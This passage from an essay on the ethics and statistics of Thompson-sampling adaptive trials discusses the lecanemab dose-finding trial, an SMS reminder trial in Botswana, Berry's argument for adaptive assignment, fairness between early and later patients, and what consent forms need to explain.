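The restriction was sensible, but it confounded the comparison between regimens. Most people on the top regimen were non-carriers and nearly everyone on the next one was a carrier, so a difference between the two groups could come from the gene or from the dose. The top regimen slowed decline by 30% relative to placebo at 18 months on the trial's main scale. When Swanson and colleagues pooled the two 10 mg/kg groups, which made the share of carriers similar to that on placebo, the figure fell to 20%. Part of that drop reflects the weaker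 monthly regimen. The 2026 review *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* also lists the genetic imbalance as a limitation of the trial.

The trial missed its main goal. After 12 months, the top regimen had a 64% probability of slowing decline by at least a quarter, below the 80% the protocol required. The same regimen later succeeded in a phase III trial of 1,795 people, where dementia scores worsened by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo. The algorithm had therefore concentrated patients on a dose that works, although a trial that randomised patients equally across doses might have picked it too.

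This concentration led to more brain swelling, because the algorithm used only patients' scores on tests of thinking and daily function. It sent 68% of the lecanemab patients to the two regimens where swelling was most common. The trial had 46 cases, while an equal split would have produced about 33 at the rates in the table. All of them resolved and only five caused symptoms, but an algorithm like this would have assigned doses the same way if the side effect had been more dangerous.

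Participants had the same chance of being assigned to placebo as to the leading regimen, so 29% got placebo, compared with the 17% expected with six equal groups. This helps the comparison with placebo, but it conflicts with Thompson's hope of sparing patients the inferior treatment.

### An AI-designed tablet

Quotient Sciences (2026), a company that develops and tests drugs, announced in May 2026 that it had begun a phase I study in Britain. A machine-learning algorithm from the company Intrepid Labs helped design the formulation of an "oral solid dose", which means a product such as a tablet or capsule, rather than choosing how much to give. The study tests the product's safety in healthy volunteers and how their bodies handle it.

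The announcement doesn't name the algorithm. Pinching (2026), in *Quotient and Acesion partner on ai‑enhanced formulation*, describes Quotient's system as active machine learning with Bayesian optimisation, which includes Thompson sampling among many other methods. Neither account suggests that an algorithm chose each volunteer's dose.

### Thompson sampling by text message

Exploration is much easier to defend when a bad choice does little harm. In *Protocol for an automated, pragmatic, embedded, adaptive randomised controlled trial* (2022), Allen, Ratshaa and colleagues planned to use Thompson sampling to choose reminders for parents in Botswana whose children had failed a school eye test. Only about half of these children attended their follow-up appointments. The trial would begin with the standard text message and a new one that mentioned the child's schoolwork, then add versions of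 both with a recorded voice message six weeks later.

Every 24 hours, a computer would calculate the probability that each message was the best and assign messages the next day with those probabilities. The prior for each message centred on 50% attendance, with a 90% interval from 44% to 56%. That prior carries about as much weight as data from 200 earlier families, which would keep the first few results from changing the assignment probabilities much. The trial would stop when one message had more than a 95% probability of being best, or when there was more than a 95% probability that the remaining messages differed by less than one percentage point. Otherwise it would end after three months.

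If the new message raised attendance from 50% to 55%, an even split would typically reach the first rule's threshold after about 1,400 families, or nine days at about 160 referrals a day. The second rule would almost never apply, because it needs about 19,000 families per message and three months would bring only about 10,000 in total. If the messages were equally good, the trial would run to its limit or pick a winner by chance. That would be a serious flaw in a drug trial, but here it would mean sending one of two equally good texts.

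Appointments were about a week after referral, and the software recorded every child as absent until someone checked them in. If the computer counted children whose appointments hadn't happened yet, the message it had recently chosen most often would look worse than it was.

The investigators did not plan to ask for consent. Allen and colleagues argued that the risk was negligible and that asking would burden families more than the message itself, and ethics committees in London and Botswana agreed. This argument depends on the harm being very small, so it can't justify omitting consent in a dose-finding trial.

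### How much patients gain when the odds change

Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, argues for adaptive trials on ethical grounds. In Berry's view, patients in a trial matter as much as those who fall ill after it ends, so doctors should use earlier patients' results when treating later ones. Equally randomised trials keep results from doctors so that they don't have to decide whether to act on them, and Berry considers this deliberate ignorance unethical in itself. Berry also wants to revise the Belmont Report, the founding document of US research ethics, which separates research, meant to produce general knowledge, from practice, meant to help the patient. Berry has a stake in adaptive trials, since Berry Consultants supplied statisticians for both the levocarnitine and the lecanemab trials.

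Berry supports the argument with a calculation for two treatments whose success rates each have a uniform prior, where doctors want as many successes as possible. Equal randomisation gives an average success rate of 50%. The best possible strategy averages 55.6% with four patients and 64.9% with 100, close to the 66.7% that doctors could achieve if they knew from the start which treatment was better.

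These gains are real, but they depend on an unusually large difference between treatments. Under two uniform priors, the treatments differ by 33 percentage points on average, while Sokolova and colleagues note that drugs reaching phase III typically improve outcomes by only a few points. As the difference shrinks, adaptation can gain less and goes wrong more often.

Suppose a trial tests two doses, and the better one works half the time. The trial gives each dose to 50 patients, then applies Thompson's rule once, with uniform priors, to set the odds of assigning each dose to the next 100 patients.

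| Success rate of the worse dose | Average share of the next 100 on the worse dose | Extra successes compared with an equal split | Trials that favour the worse dose | Trials that give it odds of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14.7 | under 0.1% | almost none |
| 40% | 24% | 2.6 | 13% | 3% |
| 45% | 36% | 0.7 | 27% | 8% |

These results give both sides some support. Patients do better on average in every row, as Berry argues. But when the doses' success rates differ by five percentage points, more than a quarter of trials steer patients towards the worse dose, and the average gain is less than one success per 100 patients. Equal randomisation produces only small, accidental imbalances.

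Defenders can reply that the mistake does little harm in the cases where it is common. If the rule puts 80 of those 100 patients on a dose with a success rate five percentage points lower, the expected number of successes is 1.5 lower than with an equal split. This reply is good when a failure means a slower recovery. It is weaker when a failure is a death, or when the algorithm measures only benefit and the favoured dose also has more side effects, as in the lecanemab trial.

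### What a weaker comparison costs later patients

Unequal groups also make a comparison less precise. If 160 of 200 patients get one dose and 40 get the other, the trial measures the difference only as precisely as an even split of 128 patients would. The levocarnitine trial partly avoided this problem by keeping about a third of patients on placebo, so assigning more patients to the leading dose strengthened its comparison with placebo.

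Whether the loss matters depends on how many people will take the drug afterwards. Suppose one dose helps 10 more patients in 100 than another. In a trial of 200 people, equal randomisation produces 10 fewer successes on average than giving everyone the better dose. If 10,000 people later take whichever dose the trial recommends, a design that recommends the worse dose one percentage point more often also loses 10 successes on average. If only 200 people take it later, the design would have to recommend the worse dose 50 points more often to lose as many.

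Berry largely accepts this. For coronary artery disease, which kills about 380,000 Americans a year, Berry concedes that randomising hundreds or thousands of people may be close to the best solution. Tay–Sachs disease affects fewer than 50 US newborns a year, and Berry thinks randomising them would be unethical. Berry would instead give every available patient the new treatment until the death rate showed it was no better than standard care. Most dose-finding trials concern diseases between these extremes.

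In simulations by Sokolova and colleagues, the optimal Bayesian design needed 14 to 26 patients per group, compared with 42 to 100 for the alternatives, but it missed real differences substantially more often. A modified version missed fewer differences while still requiring fewer patients than the alternatives. The researchers recommend such designs mainly for rare diseases and for children. They also cite a trial that reached a strong conclusion after 12 patients. It tested ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. Twelve patients may be enough to show whether a treatment works, but not whether it is safe. Even if all 12 had received ECMO, a side effect that affects one patient in ten would have had a 28% chance of never appearing.

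### A different argument in phase I

Berry's argument supports adaptive assignment, but not Thompson sampling specifically. In the four-patient example, if the first patient does well on treatment 1, the best strategy always gives treatment 1 to the second patient, while Thompson's rule does so only two thirds of the time. Berry's best strategy randomises only when it has no reason to prefer either treatment.

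This matters most in phase I. Thompson sampling usually treats patients better than equal randomisation, which is the alternative in phase II. Equal randomisation is too dangerous in phase I, so the alternatives there are methods that always choose the dose that currently looks best, like the continual reassessment method (CRM). By Berry's own standard, the current patient is then usually better off without the random draw. The draw is justified only if it helps later patients, for example by moving a trial off a low dose where it would otherwise stay.

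### Early and late patients

Patients who enrol later in an adaptive trial benefit more, because their treatment is chosen using earlier patients' results. In Berry's four-patient example, Thompson's rule would give the first patient a 50.0% chance of success, the second 52.8% and the third 54.9%. In the levocarnitine trial, a quarter of the first 40 patients got the 18 g dose, compared with 46% of those who enrolled later.

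The best reply to the charge of unfairness is that early patients lose nothing, because the first 40 had the same odds as they would have had in an equally randomised trial. Later patients always benefit to some extent from what medicine has learned by treating earlier ones. Berry states as a general principle that "it is always better to delay getting a disease". Denying later patients better odds just to keep everyone equal seems a poor kind of fairness. But this reply fails if the adaptation makes the trial longer or its final answer less reliable.

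Patients with a slow disease could also try to exploit the design by delaying enrollment. Someone with early Alzheimer's disease who understood the design might wait a year to join, and if everyone did so, the trial would have no data with which to adapt its assignments. This problem doesn't arise in septic shock because patients can't wait. Keeping the current odds secret reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it, because patients can still work out that joining later is probably better.

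The lecanemab trial was also unequal because participants kept their assigned regimen for 18 months, even after the algorithm had mostly stopped assigning it to new participants. By the final analysis, the two smallest groups, totaling 103 people, were on regimens with a 1% and a 3% probability of being the target. They did not benefit from the accumulating results. Letting participants switch could have helped them, but it would have somewhat weakened the comparison between regimens.

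### What patients would have to know

For consent to mean much, investigators would have to explain that the odds change and what they depend on. For a trial like the one of lecanemab, the core of the form might read:

> A computer will choose your dose at random. You are more likely to get a dose that has worked well for earlier participants, but you may get one that looks worse. People who join later may have better odds than you. The computer uses only your scores on tests of thinking and daily function. Doctors will check for side effects separately, and they may stop your treatment. You will stay on your dose even if another one later looks better.

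The last sentence is probably the hardest to accept, and many investigators would be tempted to leave it out of their forms. They should also explain whether they will tell participants about new risks, and what happens to people who turn out to be especially vulnerable, as the ApoE4 carriers did.

Telling patients their exact odds of getting each dose could bias the trial. If staff knew that patients had a 70% chance of getting one dose this month, they would know which dose was doing best and might change whom they enrolled. A consent form could instead give the range that simulations predict, for example that no dose will have odds below 5% or above 80%. Patients would then know how uneven the odds might be without learning which dose is currently favored.

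Many patients in septic shock are too ill to decide, so relatives often have to consent for them. The selepressin trial had to start treatment within 12 hours of the patient first needing blood-pressure drugs, which leaves families little time to understand how an algorithm sets the odds of each dose. They probably most need to know that chance will decide the dose, that the drug may not help, and who can stop it.

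Phase I volunteers most need to know the highest dose anyone has taken so far, how many people took it and for how long, and how much higher a dose the computer may assign. If the trial uses Thompson sampling, investigators should also tell them that the computer may choose a patient's dose partly to learn about it, even when another dose looks better for that patient.
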